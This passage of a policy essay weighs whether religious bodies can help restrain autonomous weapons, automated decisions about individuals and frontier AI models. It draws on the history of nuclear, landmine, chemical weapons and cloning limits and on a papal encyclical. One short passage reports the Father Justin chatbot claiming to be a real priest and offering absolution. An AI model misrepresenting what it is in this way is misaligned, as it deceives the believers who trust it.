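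Limits on autonomous weapons would be much harder to check than limits on earlier technologies. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium. The landmine treaty has no inspectors, but members report the mines they destroy, and mines in the ground are evidence of use. A clinic could hide a cloned embryo, though a DNA test could expose a cloned child. But a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that doesn't, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that an army could also change the software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest restricting features that outsiders can see, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. Such a ban would be easier to check, but the war in Ukraine has made armies depend on these drones.

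Automated decisions are easier to police, because a court can order an agency to produce its files and punish it if it refuses. No authority has that power over countries. For the most capable models, Mauricio Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that rules on development using very large numbers of chips look relatively easy to verify. Hatz reports that this approach is limited because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect than uranium, and because someone can copy a trained model without the chips used to train it.

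**Victims.** Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later nuclear tests have told their stories for decades, and amputees told theirs to the diplomats who banned mines. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, so opponents of human cloning could speak only of children who might be harmed. People attacked by an autonomous weapon may never learn that no human chose them as targets. People turned down by an algorithm often do not know why, and the encyclical warns that "a veneer of neutrality and objectivity" makes such refusals hard to challenge.

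The worst harms people fear from more capable models have not happened yet, but building AI already affects people in poorer countries. At the encyclical's launch, the theologian Léocadie Lushombo pointed to the mining of minerals for AI hardware and called AI potentially "colonial", according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

A clear line is harder to draw for AI than for some earlier technologies. A state either has a nuclear warhead or does not, though enriching uranium can bring it very close to having one. The landmine treaty sounds absolute, but Scharre and Lamberth note that its drafters put the complications into the definitions, which exclude anti-tank mines. A law against cloned babies can simply forbid placing a cloned embryo in a womb. For AI weapons, Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", because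 armies also use AI to schedule repairs. A rule that a person must decide every benefit claim is clear on paper, but an official who signs 200 refusals a day would satisfy it. A limit on the computing power used in training gives regulators a number to enforce, but the number soon goes out of date as better methods let developers get more from the same computing power.

Autonomous weapons are the hardest AI systems to restrain, because they are nearly as hard to give up as nuclear weapons and much easier to build and hide. Restraint looks more achievable for AI decisions about individuals than it did for landmines, because these decisions have little military value and national courts can enforce the rules. The most capable models resemble nuclear weapons in the 1940s in that they have few builders and need a scarce physical ingredient, but their builders are companies and they have many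 peaceful uses.

### Stigma, interest or difficulty?

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) reports the historian Alex Roland's view that a new military technology "opens the door" but people decide whether to go through it. The reasons people have sometimes declined are disputed.

Religious authorities have tried to restrict technology before. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians and called the practice "hateful to God". By the end of the century crossbows were widely used. Scharre and Lamberth think the objection was partly social, since a crossbow let a peasant with little training kill an armoured knight.

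Japan came much closer to giving up guns, for about 250 years. In 1607 its government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city. It approved almost no orders except its own and put the gunsmiths on salaries, so they had little reason to complain. This worked because a single government controlled every producer and faced no serious foreign threat. The policy ended after American warships arrived in 1853 with guns that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannon fired only 6- to 8-pound shot. A government could control a few AI companies in much the same way, but it would have foreign rivals from the start.

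People who credit stigma for restraint on weapons can cite the example of poison. The Hindu Laws of Manu, an ancient legal text, told warriors not to use poisoned, barbed or burning weapons. Nobody knows whether ancient warriors obeyed, but Scharre and Lamberth think that old prohibitions like this probably helped modern bans on chemical weapons succeed. If so, the religious influence acted slowly, over more than 2,000 years.

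Self-interest also explains some of this history. Before the 1925 ban on using gas in war was ratified, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law does. Bashar al-Assad's use of gas against Syrians who could not retaliate in kind fits this explanation. But fear of retaliation cannot explain why most governments have not used gas even against weak enemies, so stigma probably restrains them too.

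The third explanation is that people gave up things that did not work or cost too much. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that this explanation is accepted too readily. People remember the weapons that were built and often forget those that were abandoned. When a government drops a weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. His examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries considered or began, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

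Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint and says that many need more analysis. Some look weak, such as his suggestion that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries explain at least as much. He also concedes that moral concern was the real motive in only a few cases, and that AI lacks many of the features that made past restraint possible. For instance, AI developers can sell useful products at every stage, whereas an atomic aeroplane had no value until it could fly.

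The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test, counting only cases where concern about ethics or harm to others overcame a strong incentive. One is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but scientists and environmental groups have opposed the experiments it would first require. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test treatments or vaccines.

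These cases show that objectors can hold back something very valuable, but none of the three is a weapon. A company that waits to build a better AI model falls behind, while a country that waits on geoengineering does not, because geoengineering would cool everyone's climate.

The landmine withdrawals fit the view that stigma works until a government feels its survival is at stake. Poland and Finland kept the ban while Russia seemed a distant danger and withdrew when the danger seemed closer. Cloning will test the third explanation. If laboratories learn to clone people safely and governments still forbid it, difficulty was not the only reason for restraint.

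### Where religious bodies would be expected to matter

If these patterns hold, religious bodies should have the most influence on automated decisions about individuals. Governments can accept restraint here without serious loss, and the religious argument that someone must answer for a decision still holds when put in secular terms. Churches, mosques and synagogues also run food banks, schools and legal clinics, where they meet people whom a program has refused. The landmine campaign had no central office, as Williams recalls, so each group did the work that suited it. A similar campaign on automated decisions could ask religious charities to collect cases and bring claimants to meet legislators.

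Religious bodies can also act within the institutions they run. Catholic hospitals treat about one in seven American hospital patients, so a shared rule on which decisions their software may make would affect many people without any new law. Religious bodies would probably have less success where the public has little sympathy for those affected, such as prisoners or migrants. The American churches were slow to respond to torture, which suggests that believers may not have much more sympathy for such people than their neighbours do.

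If autonomous weapons follow the nuclear pattern, churches will help governments without advanced weapons write a ban that the major military powers refuse to join. Talks in Geneva, where those powers can block a treaty, have not yet produced one. Powerful states may still accept a limit that makes them safer. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both had a self-interested reason to agree, since a software error could lead to their own deaths. But the promise is hard to check, because outsiders cannot see what software another country's commanders rely on.

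Religious bodies will probably have their least influence on how fast companies build more capable models, as long as governments think they are in a race. Hatz reports the argument that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each knew that the other could destroy it. If governments came to fear their own AI as much as a rival's, they might want limits whatever religious bodies said. If scientists widely agreed that the next models were too dangerous to build, religious bodies could join them, as they did on cloning. But a limit based on safety might end once developers solved the problem.

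A disaster could also change what is possible. Hatz describes how, between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously considered plans for international control of nuclear technology that would normally have seemed naive. The moment passed quickly for the churches too. The Federal Council of Churches condemned the atomic bombings in 1946 but accepted retaliation in 1950. Religious bodies that want to use such a moment would need to decide beforehand what to ask for.

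Religious bodies might have more influence over AI researchers than they had over military officers in the Cold War. No wave of Catholic officers refused nuclear orders in the 1980s, and the armed forces could have replaced any who did. AI companies, by contrast, compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. The encyclical makes a special appeal to developers, and a few dozen resignations over a dangerous project could hurt a company more than a critical sermon would. This influence depends on how many of these researchers care what a religious body thinks, which nobody appears to have measured.

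### What is new

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, and they also sign the treaties that limit them. In digital technology, according to the encyclical, large companies hold more power than states. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch" between those with the leverage to govern AI and those with an interest in doing so. This weakens the Holy See's special position, because it can vote at diplomatic conferences but not in company boardrooms. It has tried to make up for this with the Minerva Dialogues, its long-running talks with executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn.

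Private ownership also lets believers boycott AI, which they could not do with ballistic missiles. A parish, a religious school or a family can cancel a subscription, but this has little effect unless a religious body organises it, because customers are scattered and the products are convenient.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI can talk to people about God. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains the Catholic faith, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest called Father Justin. Users soon reported that it claimed to be a real priest and had offered to absolve them of their sins, which Catholics believe only an ordained priest can do. Within days Catholic Answers turned the character into a layman. It could correct the mistake because it owned the chatbot, but religious bodies have no such control over what a general chatbot tells a believer who asks whether a fatwa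 applies to her or what the pope thinks of AI.

Chatbots could help religious bodies as well as harm them. Few American Catholics in the 1980s heard about the bishops' nuclear letter from the pulpit, whereas a chatbot could explain a 43,000-word encyclical to anyone who asked. But the company that makes the chatbot would decide how it handles disputes within a faith, so religious leaders would depend on the companies they want to restrain to convey part of their teaching.

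A further difficulty is how quickly AI models change. The American bishops took two and a half years to write their letter, and thirty-five years passed between John Paul II's conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence and Francis's condemnation of possessing the weapons. The weapons did not change very much over those thirty-five years, but AI models change completely in far less time.

Rules also go out of date when they describe a technology too closely. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned shells that spread poison gas, and in 1915 the German army released gas from cylinders instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules for new technologies last longer when, like the ban on lasers intended to blind people, they concern a weapon's purpose. Many religious demands already take this form. A rule that a named person must be able to explain every refused claim would apply to a spreadsheet,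 a language model or any later system an agency buys.
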